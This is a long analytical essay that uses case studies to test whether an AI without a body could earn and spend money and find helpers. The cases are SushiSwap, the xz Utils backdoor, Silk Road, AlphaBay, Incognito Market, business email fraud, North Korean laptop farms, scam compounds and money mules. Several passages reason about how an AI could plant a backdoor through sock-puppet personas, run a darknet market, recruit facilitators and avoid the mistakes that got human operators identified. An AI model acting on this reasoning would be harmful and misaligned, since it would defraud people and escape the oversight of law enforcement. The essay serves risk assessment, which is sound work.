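SushiSwap was a copy of Uniswap, a program that lets people exchange one cryptocurrency for another without a company in the middle. Some users deposit currencies in a common pool, and others pay a small fee to trade against it. Anyone could read and reuse Uniswap's code. According to *Is the SushiSwap saga a preview of a new wave* (Morris and Hackett, 2020), a developer called Chef Nomi, whose profile picture was a cartoon panda, copied it in late August 2020. Chef Nomi's main addition was a token called SUSHI, which promised its owners a share of the new exchange's revenue and a vote on how to run it.

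People earned SUSHI by putting money into Uniswap and then placing their deposit receipts with SushiSwap, which planned to move the deposits to its own pools later. At first, this increased Uniswap's deposits from $300 million to $1.6 billion as people sought the new token.

Chef Nomi had reserved a tenth of all SUSHI for developers and was in practice the only developer. In early September he exchanged these tokens for 38,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The price of SUSHI fell by 73%, according to CoinDesk, and users accused him of an exit scam, in which a founder sells their holdings and disappears. He replied that he was staying, and that without any tokens he could concentrate on the technology instead of the price. Few people accepted this. Within days he handed control of the project to Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the crypto exchange FTX, who oversaw the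 move of more than $800 million from Uniswap to SushiSwap.

On September 11 Chef Nomi gave back all the ether, then worth about $14 million, and promised to take no further part in decisions. The Block's *Pseudonymous SushiSwap founder returns 38,000 ETH to project treasury after public outcry* (2020) quotes his apology, in which he wrote that he had been emotional, greedy and afraid. He didn't say what he had been afraid of. One guess is that he worried spending the ether would reveal who he was, since anyone could watch it on the blockchain.

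The large sums were the depositors' money. Chef Nomi himself gained $14 million, which he kept for less than a week, and brief control of a project that other people valued at far more. As far as the public record goes, he needed nothing offline, because he and his users dealt only in cryptocurrency. He might have needed a bank or an exchange with identity checks if he had tried to buy a house.

It did not take much originality either. Swerve, a copy of a different crypto service, attracted $380 million within 12 hours of its launch around the same time, according to Morris and Hackett. Investors in the summer of 2020 were looking for places to put money, and would put it into a clone if the rewards were high enough. Most new tokens fail, so two successes in one boom are a poor guide to the odds at other times.

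### Jia Tan

Unlike Nakamoto and Chef Nomi, Jia Tan depended on the goodwill of one particular person, Lasse Collin. Collin was a programmer who had helped to design the xz file format in the 2000s and maintained the software for it, XZ Utils, as an unpaid hobby. As maintainer, he decided which changes, or patches, to accept from volunteers. XZ Utils compresses files, and over the years it had become part of many versions of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet.

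*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and the project's records. Jia Tan sent a first patch, a small settings file for text editors, in October 2021. More patches followed, which Cox considers harmless even in hindsight. By April 2022 Collin had accepted four.

Then someone called Jigar Kumar complained that patches sat on the mailing list for years, and later wrote that the project needed a new maintainer. Someone called Dennis Ens asked whether Collin was still maintaining a related version. Collin apologised for being slow and explained that he had long-term mental health problems, that xz was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it, but that Collin should know his limits and hand part of the work to someone else. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically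 a co-maintainer.

The complainers, who made demands of Collin that only Jia Tan seemed able to meet, were probably invented. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in lists leaked from hacked websites, and they never wrote to the mailing list again.

Jia Tan was adding code to the project directly by December 30, 2022, 14 months after the first patch, and published a release of the software in March 2023. A co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Jia Tan also had a say in what went into each release, received some of the bug reports and, by January 2024, controlled the project's website. The position gave Jia Tan credibility with outsiders too, because the people who assemble a version of Linux have little reason to doubt the maintainer of a widely used program who tells them a new release is ready.

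In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers, in a new release and then urged the developers of Fedora and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, to adopt it. A new set of otherwise unknown accounts argued for it at Debian, another version. The release reached test editions of Debian and Fedora. If it had reached the standard editions, whoever was behind Jia Tan could have run commands on a vast number of servers without logging in.

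Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while investigating a half-second delay, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. He warned Debian privately on March 28, less than five weeks after the release, and told the public the next day. Nobody who had worked with Jia Tan had given a warning.

This was a very near miss, but the attack came close to failing even without Freund. In early March, developers had approved a routine cleanup of another Linux component that, as Cox points out, would have stopped the backdoor from working. Jia Tan, who had worked patiently for more than two years, may have been rushing to get the release adopted before that change spread.

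Jia Tan gained a position of trust and, as far as anyone knows, never made money from it or used the backdoor. No offline input is known, but somebody had to pay for a skilled programmer's time for more than two years, which is one reason to suspect an organisation. An AI would need computing power instead of a salary, and it could also play the other personas, including Kumar and Ens, at almost no extra cost.

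### Earning trust without a known identity

Strangers trust someone more easily when they know who that person is, because they can check the person's past and sue them if necessary. Nakamoto, Chef Nomi and Jia Tan used pseudonyms, so each had to give people another reason to trust them.

Anyone could inspect Nakamoto's program, and people who ran their own copy did not have to trust Nakamoto about how many coins existed or who owned them. But people who read open code can miss what they aren't looking for. The published code had always handled the extranonce counter in the way that made Patoshi's blocks identifiable, but Lerner did not describe this until 2013. Jia Tan hid the backdoor in test files that other programmers had no reason to study.

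Chef Nomi attracted users to SushiSwap by offering them money. They could estimate their rewards from public rules, and most of the code was copied from software they already used, so his character seemed to matter little. Offering money attracts users quickly, and it does not require a human founder, since buyers have also put money into a token linked to Truth Terminal, an AI account on social media. But the support can disappear just as quickly. When Chef Nomi sold his tokens, his users had no other reason to stand by him, and the project passed to Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, whose identity was public. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers. A court could send him to prison because his identity was known, although that had not kept him honest.

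Jia Tan offered useful work, which was the slowest method and the only one that gave a stranger the power to make changes that nobody else checked. A long record of good patches is evidence of skill but only weak evidence of good intentions, because a patient attacker will produce the same record as an honest volunteer. Jia Tan also succeeded partly because Collin was tired and ill and nobody else was offering to do the job. A project with several active maintainers would have been much harder to take over this way.

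Maintainers might be less welcoming to an AI that tried Jia Tan's method now, since those who know what happened to Collin have good reason to be wary of a helpful stranger.

The xz case also counts against part of Lee's argument about trust, since Collin shared control of his project with someone he apparently knew only through messages. But Lee's main doubt was about people who knowingly conspire. Collin believed a volunteer was helping him, and SushiSwap's depositors believed they were investing. Once they learned otherwise, the depositors forced Chef Nomi out within days, and Collin took back the xz website.

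## Operators of darknet markets

A person who buys illegal drugs from a stranger online cannot go to court if the stranger takes the money and sends nothing. Darknet markets exist largely to solve this problem. They are websites on Tor, a network that makes it hard to find out where a site's servers are or who is visiting it, and their users pay in cryptocurrency. Buyers and sellers who do not trust each other have to trust the market's operator, whom they know only by a pseudonym.

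### What an operator does

*United States of America v. Alexandre Cazes* (2017), the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of the founder of the darknet market AlphaBay, describes how a sale worked. A buyer chose something to buy after moving cryptocurrency into an account that AlphaBay controlled. The site held the payment in escrow until the buyer reported that the goods had arrived, then paid the seller and kept a percentage. If the two sides disagreed, one of the site's moderators could refund the buyer. Buyers also rated sellers, and every seller had to leave a deposit with the site before listing anything.

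An operator can work from anywhere, because the job consists of running servers, writing software, holding money and reading complaints. Storing, packing and posting drugs can't be done online, so the sellers do it and take the physical risks. Police can place an order like any other customer and examine the parcel. King (2026), in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*, reports that an international operation against darknet drug dealers led to 354 arrests between May 2025 and October 2026. Police also seized 5.7 tonnes of drugs and 209 firearms.

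Alexandre Cazes's lawyer tried to use this division of labour as a defence. He told the Los Angeles Times (*AlphaBay sold drugs, guns and hacking tools online*, 2017) that none of the indictment's 16 counts accused Cazes of taking part in a sale. The defence was unlikely to succeed, since a jury had already convicted another operator of drug trafficking. But an operator who takes no part in sales doesn't need a body, which is why the job suits an AI.

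The sellers are facilitators, and an operator does not have to recruit them one by one. Once a market has customers, sellers apply and pay to join. However, they work for themselves. A dealer who sells cocaine on the market has not agreed to rent a warehouse or run errands for its operator.

### Silk Road

Silk Road opened in 2011 and became the largest darknet market of its day. Its operator, an American named Ross Ulbricht, called himself Dread Pirate Roberts, after a fictional pirate whose name passes from one man to the next. According to the appeals court's opinion in his case, *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017), prosecutors said that thousands of sellers had used the site to sell about $183 million worth of illegal drugs by the autumn of 2013. Ulbricht earned millions in commissions.

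The venture began partly offline. In 2010 Ulbricht grew hallucinogenic mushrooms to give the new site something cheap to attract customers, and a friend who knew his real name helped him with the programming. A new market has trouble attracting buyers before it has sellers, and vice versa. Ulbricht got past that stage partly by selling his own crop, whereas an AI would have had to persuade someone else to sell first.

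Once the site was busy, Ulbricht managed it by messaging a small staff of administrators and software engineers through a private chat program. A doctor who advised customers about drugs sent him weekly reports. An outsider could replace a staff member without Ulbricht noticing. When an administrator called Cirrus agreed to help the government, a federal agent took over the account and kept chatting with Ulbricht as Cirrus.

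On October 1, 2013, the same agent was messaging Ulbricht, who was sitting in a public library in San Francisco. The agent asked him to look at some messages on the site, waited until he logged in, and signalled to colleagues in the library, who arrested him and took his laptop while it was open. It held about $18 million in bitcoin, thousands of pages of chats with his staff, and a journal about running Silk Road.

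A jury convicted Ulbricht in February 2015, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison that May. He had spent more than 11 years in custody when President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

### Paying for what one cannot see

In March 2013 a seller called FriendlyChemist threatened to publish information about thousands of Silk Road's users. Ulbricht contacted Redandwhite, supposedly the blackmailer's supplier, and paid him $150,000 in bitcoin to kill FriendlyChemist. Redandwhite sent a photograph that seemed to show the body. Ulbricht then paid him another $500,000 to kill a user called Tony76 and three associates.

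No evidence has emerged that any of the five killings took place. Lynch recounts that prosecutors thought Redandwhite had taken the money and invented the murders. Ulbricht could not have known from the messages alone whether Redandwhite and FriendlyChemist were different people.

An expert traced the payments to wallets on Ulbricht's laptop, where he had also kept notes about the killings. His lawyers said he had only fantasised about murder, and Courthouse News reports that his defenders point out he was never charged over these killings. The judge who sentenced him found it more likely than not that he had ordered all five and believed they would happen.

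A sixth case began in January 2013, when someone used the account of an administrator called Flush, whose real name was Curtis Green, to steal $350,000 in bitcoin from Silk Road's users. Ulbricht could see which account had taken the money but not who was using it, so he blamed Green and paid $80,000 to someone called Nob to have him killed. Nob was Carl Force, a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agent posing as a drug dealer, and he faked the murder. According to the criminal complaint that Lynch cites, the thief was Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent who had access to Green's account. Prosecutors in Maryland charged Ulbricht over the plot, but he never stood trial for it.

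As Nob, Force also charged Ulbricht $40,000 for false identity documents and $50,000 for information from a corrupt official who did not exist. As French Maid, he took about $100,000 more for news of the government's investigation. Force did work on the investigation, but Ulbricht had no reliable way to check that either. Force kept the money, and he and Bridges later went to prison. Altogether, Ulbricht paid Redandwhite and Force about $920,000.

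Ulbricht did see through one lie. Force, using yet another name, demanded $250,000 to keep quiet about the true identity of Dread Pirate Roberts, which he said was Anand Athavale. Ulbricht, who was himself Dread Pirate Roberts, dismissed this as "bogus".

Buyers on Silk Road could open a parcel before releasing payment, and its owner, Ulbricht, could test the code his engineers wrote. But when he hired a killer, his only evidence of the work was the messages and photographs the killer sent. A remote employer has the same problem with many kinds of physical work, because the only account of the job may come from the person paid to do it.

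Defenders of the lower-bound argument expect an AI to pay people for physical jobs, but Ulbricht's case shows that people may take the money without doing the job. An AI could ask for live video or send a second stranger to check on the first. The second stranger may lie too, and when the job is illegal, every extra witness could go to the police. Lawful work is easier to check because an employer can send an inspector. The employer can also sue a contractor who doesn't deliver, although suing requires a legal identity.

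### AlphaBay and Incognito Market

AlphaBay opened in December 2014 and soon became much larger than Silk Road. DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017) reports that it had more than 350,000 listings when police closed it in July 2017, compared with about 14,000 on Silk Road when that site closed. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* reports that AlphaBay had a staff of only eight to ten, including a public relations manager and people who watched for scams.

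Prosecutors calculated that AlphaBay's users deposited about $450 million in bitcoin between May 2015 and February 2017. Cazes charged a commission of 2% to 4%, which would have brought in $9 million to $18 million. His lawyer said the government had exaggerated the site's business. No jury weighed the evidence, because Cazes died in a Thai jail a week after his arrest, apparently by suicide.

*AlphaBay Admin Had $8 Million in Bitcoin and Altcoins* (Torpey, 2017) reports that Cazes had just over $23 million in assets, including about $8.8 million in cryptocurrency. He and his wife also owned a Lamborghini, a Porsche, homes in several countries and a hotel in Thailand. CoinDesk's *US Government Seizes Lambo and Crypto Millions from Dead Dark Web Kingpin* reports that in September 2018 the US government won the right to keep his property.

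Cazes is better evidence than Nakamoto that someone can earn money under a pseudonym and spend it, because Nakamoto has hardly touched a much larger fortune. But Cazes spent the money under his own name, and he needed a bank to live on AlphaBay's profits, although the market itself did not need one. *Application and Order for Publication* (2017), a court notice about the forfeiture, lists Bangkok Bank accounts in his name and his wife's, and cars with Bangkok number plates.

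Rui-Siang Lin, who called himself Pharaoh, was 18 or 19 when he helped start Incognito Market in October 2020, and he was still at university in Taiwan when he took charge of it in early 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* says the market handled more than 640,000 drug sales, worth over $105 million, and Lin made more than $6 million. While running the market, he also taught a four-day course on cybercrime and cryptocurrency to police officers in St. Lucia.

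Incognito took 5% of each sale and charged new sellers $750 to join. Customers kept money in the site's own "bank", so Lin could take it whenever he liked. In March 2024 he stole at least $1 million. He then threatened to publish the purchase histories of buyers and sellers who did not pay him. His three years of reliable service had been a poor guide to his intentions, as Jia Tan's two years of useful patches had been.

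Police arrested Lin two months later at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York while he was traveling to Singapore, according to The Record's *Taiwanese national sentenced to 30 years for running darknet Incognito Market*. He pleaded guilty, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $105 million, many times what he had earned. Such sentences are not unusual. In October, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Co-Creator of Dark Web Marketplace Sentenced to 40 Years in Federal Prison* (2026) announced a 40-year sentence for a founder of Empire Market, another darknet market.

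### How investigators identified the operators

An old email address containing the name Alex linked Cazes to AlphaBay. Prosecutors told the Los Angeles Times that he had used it for password recovery, and that it also appeared on a comment site where he had once left a message in French. Lawfare adds that he used several of the same names inside and outside AlphaBay, including the username Alpha02.

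Lin was caught mainly through payments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Rui-Siang Lin*, a complaint sworn by an FBI officer in January 2024, traces bitcoin from Incognito's bank to a wallet that the officer believed was Pharaoh's. In 2022 that wallet paid $22.09 of the roughly $20,000 cost of an internet address that Lin had registered under his own name.

He had also tried to break the trail by swapping bitcoin for Monero, a currency that is much harder to trace. In July 2021 bitcoin went from the wallet to a swapping service, which exchanged it for 6.7681 Monero. Twenty-one minutes after the bitcoin left the wallet, the same amount of Monero arrived in an account at a cryptocurrency exchange. Lin had passed that exchange's identity check with his driving licence.

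His internet searches matched events at the market too. In July 2022 the FBI briefly took one of Incognito's servers offline to copy it. Less than an hour later, someone using Lin's Google account looked up how to deal with a crash in a program that keeps websites running. Someone also used the account to search for card games shortly before Incognito opened a casino, and for "three-way conversation" the day before Pharaoh announced a three-way chat.

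Much of the supporting evidence against Ulbricht came from his private life. Dread Pirate Roberts had said in chats that he was in Thailand, and Ulbricht's Facebook page had photographs of him there at the time. Agents found notes in his bedroom bin about improving the seller ratings, a change that Dread Pirate Roberts had just announced.

The arrests do not show that an AI running a darknet market would have been caught in the same way. It would have no holiday photographs, bedroom or driving licence of its own, and it would not have to travel through New York. Some of the mistakes, such as using an old personal email address or sending a recognisable sum to the operator's own account, were avoidable even for a person. An AI that avoided them would have been harder to identify than Cazes or Lin.

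The AI would need the licence more if it wanted to turn its profits into ordinary money. If a facilitator passed the identity check for the AI, the police could trace and question that person.

Other parts of the investigations relied on servers and payments, which a market run by an AI would also need. The FBI copied Incognito's servers several times from July 2022 onwards, and found a record of every order and the wallets that held the market's money. Incognito stayed open for 20 months after the first copy. Tracing payments also helped the case against Ulbricht, because about 89% of the bitcoin on his laptop had come from Silk Road's servers in Iceland. If the AI itself ran on rented computers, investigators might find it on the same kind of machine as the market.

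The police also caught Ulbricht and Cazes at work by giving them something to fix. Ulbricht logged in because an administrator seemed to need help. According to the forfeiture complaint that Lawfare quotes, the police took AlphaBay offline, and Cazes was trying to restart it when officers entered his house and found his laptop open. Officers couldn't find an AI at a laptop, but a conscientious AI would also respond when its website stopped working, and in doing so it might reveal where it was connecting from.

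Police can take over a market without its users hearing of any arrest. Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, a rival of AlphaBay, on June 20, 2017. When AlphaBay closed two weeks later, investigators made it look as though its operator had run off with the money, and so many customers moved to Hansa that it gained new members eight times as fast as before. They did not know who was running Hansa, just as Ulbricht had not known who was typing as Cirrus. Police could take over an AI's market in the same way, whether or not prison mattered to the AI.

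These cases show that one person with a small staff can run a market worth more than $100 million online. They are less useful for judging how such careers usually end, because the evidence comes from courts, and an operator who is never caught leaves no trial record. Lin's predecessor at Incognito, whom the complaint calls only Administrator-2, announced the market's launch in 2020 and ran it until early 2022. At about the time Lin took over, Administrator-2 stopped posting, and the name on the old posts changed to "deleted".

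## Fraud rings and workers under false identities

Darknet market operators didn't need banks because their customers paid in cryptocurrency. Large companies pay suppliers by bank transfer and hire people who can show identity documents, so anyone trying to get money from them remotely has to get past a bank or a personnel department. Some fraudsters do this on a large scale, usually with local help.

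### A false supplier

Google and Facebook regularly did business with Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese hardware manufacturer. Between 2013 and 2015, their staff received emails that seemed to come from Quanta and asked them to pay what they owed into bank accounts in Latvia and Cyprus. The staff sent more than $120 million to the wrong company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* (2019). American prosecutors did not name the victims, but a Lithuanian court did, and it put Google's share at $23 million and Facebook's at $99 million, according to Reuters' *Lithuanian pleads guilty in U.S. to massive fraud against Google, Facebook*.

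The accounts belonged to a Latvian company owned by Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian. LSM, Latvia's public broadcaster, found the company in the company register. A resident of Daugavpils had set up Quanta Computer Inc SIA on August 5, 2013, with a share capital of €1, and sold it to Rimasauskas ten days later. The registry told LSM that it only has to check a new name against those of other Latvian companies, so a Taiwanese company's name was available. The Latvian company had its address in an apartment building and never declared any turnover.

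Banks expect an explanation when a company like that receives millions of dollars, so Rimasauskas prepared forged invoices, contracts and letters for them, with false signatures and the victims' company stamps. He then quickly moved the money to other accounts in places including Slovakia, Hungary and Hong Kong.

Rimasauskas's plea hearing suggested that he had not acted alone, although the prosecutors' announcement describes the theft as carried out by one man from halfway across the globe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man involved in scheme that bilked Facebook and Google* (2019), the judge asked him why the companies had sent the money. He said he was not completely sure, because others had asked him to open bank accounts and he had done nothing with the accounts afterwards. A defendant has reason to play down his part, and Rimasauskas did admit to posing as a Quanta employee.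 But the prosecutor also told the judge that the government did not allege that he had directly induced the companies to pay. She said he had "created the infrastructure". Prosecutors mentioned co-conspirators but did not identify them.

By that account, Rimasauskas was closer to a facilitator than to someone who worked only online. Whoever wrote the emails is a better precedent for an AI, because that person could have worked from anywhere. But the emails would have earned nothing without a man willing to own a company under his real name and sign papers for its banks.

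Lithuanian police arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017, and in December 2019 a judge in New York sentenced him to five years in prison. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million, the amount he had personally obtained, and to pay another $26.5 million in restitution. Google said it had recovered its money, and Facebook said it had recovered most of what it lost.

### North Korean IT workers

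North Korea earns money from programmers who take remote jobs at Western companies under false names. Many of them live in China or Russia. They are the closest human match to an AI employed remotely. Like the AI, they provide their employer with only code, messages and calls, and they need someone else's identity because they cannot lawfully hold the job.

The best-documented case is that of Christina Chapman of Litchfield Park, Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Koreans posing as Americans get jobs at more than 300 US companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million for her and the North Korean government. She pleaded guilty in February 2025, and in July a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

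Chapman mainly provided an American address. Companies usually send a new remote employee a laptop and expect it to stay in the country where the employee claims to live. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme*, Chapman kept more than 90 such laptops in her house, which made employers think their new staff were in the United States. She sent another 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans.

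The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* describes the jobs as IT roles with six-figure salaries at employers that included a car maker and a major television network. Divided among 311 companies, $17 million is an average of about $55,000 each, or roughly half a year of such a salary. Many of the jobs therefore probably ended within months, which is still long enough for a stranger to learn a good deal about a company's systems. Infosecurity Magazine also reports an FBI warning that North Korean IT workers were holding employers' data hostage.

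Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), or only about 1% of what the scheme earned. The judge ordered her to pay that amount and to forfeit $284,000 that was due to be paid to the North Koreans, so she seems to have handled some of their wages as well as their laptops. She took most of the risk, since the police could reach her house but could not easily reach the workers.

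Chapman's case supports the idea that an AI could hire people to do physical tasks for it. She supported jobs at hundreds of companies for people whose real names she could not have checked. Her case also counts against Lee's doubt that a remote stranger could find accomplices who would help for long and hide the work, although Chapman worked for pay, which is a weaker bond than loyalty. Relying on one helper was risky, because her arrest exposed everyone she had helped. She had kept notes that matched each laptop to a company and a false identity.

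An American official quoted by WYSU (2025) said that even the North Korean government "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". Officials announcing a helper's prison sentence have a reason to stress how much the helper mattered, but somebody does have to receive a laptop sent to an American address. Even with helpers, workers using stolen identities tried and failed to get jobs at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and at the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings.

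Estimates of the whole programme are rough. Fortune put its takings at up to $600 million a year. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), a report by eleven governments that monitor sanctions on North Korea, says that an IT worker in China or Russia may earn up to $10,000 a month. The average North Korean labourer in Russia earns about $7,500 a year. If every IT worker earned $10,000 a month, it would take 5,000 of them to bring in $600 million a year, and more if most earn less. MSMT also estimates that North Korea made $450 million to $800 million from overseas labour in 2025, but that includes all kinds of workers, such as those who build drones in Russian factories. The state takes 80% to 90% of what its labourers earn abroad.

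Leaked records give smaller but firmer figures. SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026) describes research by the security firm DTEX, based on chat logs and transactions from a North Korean payment server. Between December 2025 and February 2026, $1.97 million passed directly through one sanctioned arms company, one of several organisations that handled the money. At that rate, the company would handle about $8 million a year.

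Chapman's imprisonment did not end the scheme. On October 13, 2026, the Department of Justice charged 14 people with helping the workers get jobs (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). The authorities arrested two people and seized 187 devices. Two weeks later, the US Treasury sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*). Some of those charged may have been involved before Chapman's arrest, but their number suggests that willing helpers are not especially rare.

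The workers had help from a government, which sent them abroad and ran organisations to move their wages. An AI acting alone would have to arrange the stolen identities, helpers and payments itself. But it could hold many jobs at once without getting tired, and would keep all of its pay.

### Scam compounds

Much larger sums come from online investment fraud run from South-East Asia. A scammer starts a friendly conversation by message, spends weeks or months gaining the victim's trust, and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. The scam is called pig butchering, after the practice of fattening a pig before slaughter.

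In October 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment of Chen Zhi, the founder and chairman of Prince Holding Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* also announced a court action to keep about $15 billion in bitcoin already in American custody, the department's largest forfeiture action ever. The bitcoin was worth more than 100 times what Google and Facebook lost. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday, prosecutors said the proceeds had paid for yachts, jets and a Picasso, and the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the company. Chen was at large when the charges became public, and they had not been tested at trial.

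Prince Group is a poor precedent for an AI that has no body. Its victims dealt only with someone on a screen, but it allegedly ran the scams from compounds in Cambodia that a person with only an internet connection could not have built or guarded. According to prosecutors quoted by Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, the group allegedly trafficked hundreds of workers to the compounds and made them carry out the scams, often under threat of violence. The compounds had vast dormitories, high walls and barbed wire. Chen allegedly took a direct part in managing them and kept ledgers of each one's profits.

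However, the walls were there to hold people whose job was to type messages. An AI that could keep up the conversations itself would not need dormitories or guards, and controlled trials can test whether an AI can do this. The compounds therefore show that this kind of fraud takes a great deal of labour and that criminals have found it profitable to get that labour by force, but not that the fraud requires a body. The rest of the conglomerate would be harder for an AI to replace, because it dealt in property and financial services and had a chairman who could own things.

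### Friends and neighbours

Fraudsters who work by choice also rely on people they know in person. Lusthaus and Varese studied this in *Offline and Local*, which looks at Romania, a centre of online auction fraud. The typical fraud is selling a car that does not exist. Their summary of the research, *Cybercrime as a local phenomenon* (Oxford University Press, 2017), mentions Nicolae Popescu, who made $3 million by selling hundreds of imaginary cars on eBay.

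One team writes the advertisements and deals with the buyers, while money mules in countries such as Britain and the United States collect the payments and send the money home. The Romanians call these mules "arrows". In the town of Râmnicu Vâlcea, many people in both groups knew one another from school or lived in the same neighbourhood. An arrow might be an old classmate who later learned to run the scams himself. One interviewee in the University of Oxford's *Cybercriminals are not as anonymous as we think* described a fraud that had spread "like a disease" from neighbour to neighbour.

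Romanian appeal courts decided 278 computer fraud cases between 2008 and 2010. The court at Pitești, whose area includes Râmnicu Vâlcea, heard 75 of them, about twice as many as the court in Bucharest. Local protection also helped the fraudsters. In December 2014 the authorities arrested the deputy head of Râmnicu Vâlcea's police for passing confidential information to criminals.

A fraudster who uses an old schoolmate as an arrow knows where to look if the money goes missing, whereas Ross Ulbricht had no way to check on the killers he hired by message. The researchers faced the same problem with a fixer who contacted them unsolicited and offered to introduce them to a network of cybercriminals for a very large fee. A little checking showed that many of his connections were fake.

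Lusthaus and Varese call their study an exploratory pilot. It was based on two visits in 2014 and 2015 and 17 participants, including police officers, security staff, a journalist, a hacker and a former cybercriminal. They went to places already famous for fraud, where they were likely to find groups of people who knew each other. The police officers and journalist they spoke to would not have known about someone who worked alone and told nobody. The findings show that friendships help fraud spread in some towns, but they don't show that fraud depends on friendships.

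Other research suggests that Romania is not an exception. In *The Offline Dimension of Online Crime*, Lusthaus draws on fieldwork over seven years and reports that offenders in a number of cases worked together in person. He told the University of Oxford that this had surprised him most, because he had expected cybercrime to be almost purely virtual. According to slides on Dutch research published by the Council of Europe, the core members of a group often know each other offline and find mules locally, but get their technical tools from strangers on internet forums.

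Some of the criminals Lusthaus studied met online and later met in person. This is evidence that a working relationship can start online, as any relationship with an AI would have to. But these criminals could have kept exchanging messages, which suggests they thought they would gain something by meeting in person, and an AI could not do that.

### Money mules

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, argued in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) and *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011) that online theft is limited by the supply of people who will pass on stolen money. They used this shortage to explain why criminals who had stolen millions of bank passwords were not emptying millions of accounts.

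The argument starts from an American banking rule, Regulation E. If someone makes an unauthorised electronic transfer from a customer's account and the customer reports it promptly, the customer loses at most $50 and the bank covers the rest. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, any dishonest customer could send their savings to a secret account of their own, claim that a thief had done it, and collect the same amount again from the bank. Banks could not survive if this were easy, so Florêncio and Herley conclude that making such a transfer must be hard, and just as hard for a thief with a stolen password.

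A money mule gets around the obstacle. The thief sends stolen money to the mule's account by a transfer that the bank can still reverse. The mule, who often believes this is a real job, then sends most of it on by a method that nobody can reverse, usually after showing identification and signing for it. In one of their examples, the thief takes $9,000 from a victim and the mule keeps a tenth as commission:

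| | Before anyone notices the theft | After the bank reverses the first transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief ends up with exactly what the mule owes, so Florêncio and Herley say the mule is the one who has been robbed. This seems overstated. Most mules are poor, and the 2010 paper gives a guess that banks recover only about 30% of such debts. If that is right, the banks bear most of the loss. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports another objection. The journalist Brian Krebs pointed out that the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, which Regulation E does not protect. The abstract of the magazine version is more careful than the 2011 draft and says only that the argument "suggests" that thieves pillage the mules' accounts.

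Whoever bears the loss, the bottleneck may be the supply of mules, the helpers who move the stolen money. The 2011 paper cites one network of infected computers that collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled only one transfer and were worth slightly less than $10,000 to the thieves. At one transfer per mule, using all the passwords from that network would take about 300,000 mules a year. The technology company Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that the available mules could use.

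Banks also reverse many transfers in time. The paper lists five thefts from small businesses and a charity, totaling about $5 million, of which banks blocked or recovered about $4 million.

The low price of access to bank accounts is weaker evidence that emptying an account is the hard part. Sellers on underground forums offered access for 5% or less of the money in the account, but Florêncio and Herley had earlier attributed the low prices to the number of cheats on those forums, since nobody will pay much for a password that is probably fake. They also warn that the advertised prices are only offers, and that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale.

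They reasoned from bank rules and other people's data rather than counting or interviewing mules themselves, and they limited their claims to American consumers' bank accounts. Their candidates for the bottleneck include fraud detection by banks as well as the recruitment of mules.

More recent prosecutions support the main idea but suggest that thieves can hire mules in bulk instead of finding and deceiving them one at a time. A U.S. Department of Justice indictment of a group called QQAAZZ describes people from Georgia, Latvia, Bulgaria and elsewhere whose bank accounts received money that other cybercriminals had stolen. In another case, four people used false documents and shell companies to open accounts for an online vehicle sales fraud that took at least $5.3 million from dozens of buyers between 2019 and 2021. The Department of Justice quotes the prosecutor as saying that online fraudsters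 could not profit without such people.

An AI might find helpers more easily than a human thief could, because much of the work is writing convincing messages to strangers, and an AI could write to a great many of them. But banks would still freeze the accounts just as quickly, and with more messages sent, more people could report the offer.

### When the loot is cryptocurrency

Florêncio and Herley's argument depends on banks that can reverse a transfer and must reimburse the victim. With bitcoin, nobody can reverse a confirmed payment and no bank owes the sender a refund. Rui-Siang Lin already controlled the coins of Incognito Market's customers, so he needed no mule to steal them. The bottleneck Florêncio and Herley describe does not apply at the moment of such a theft.

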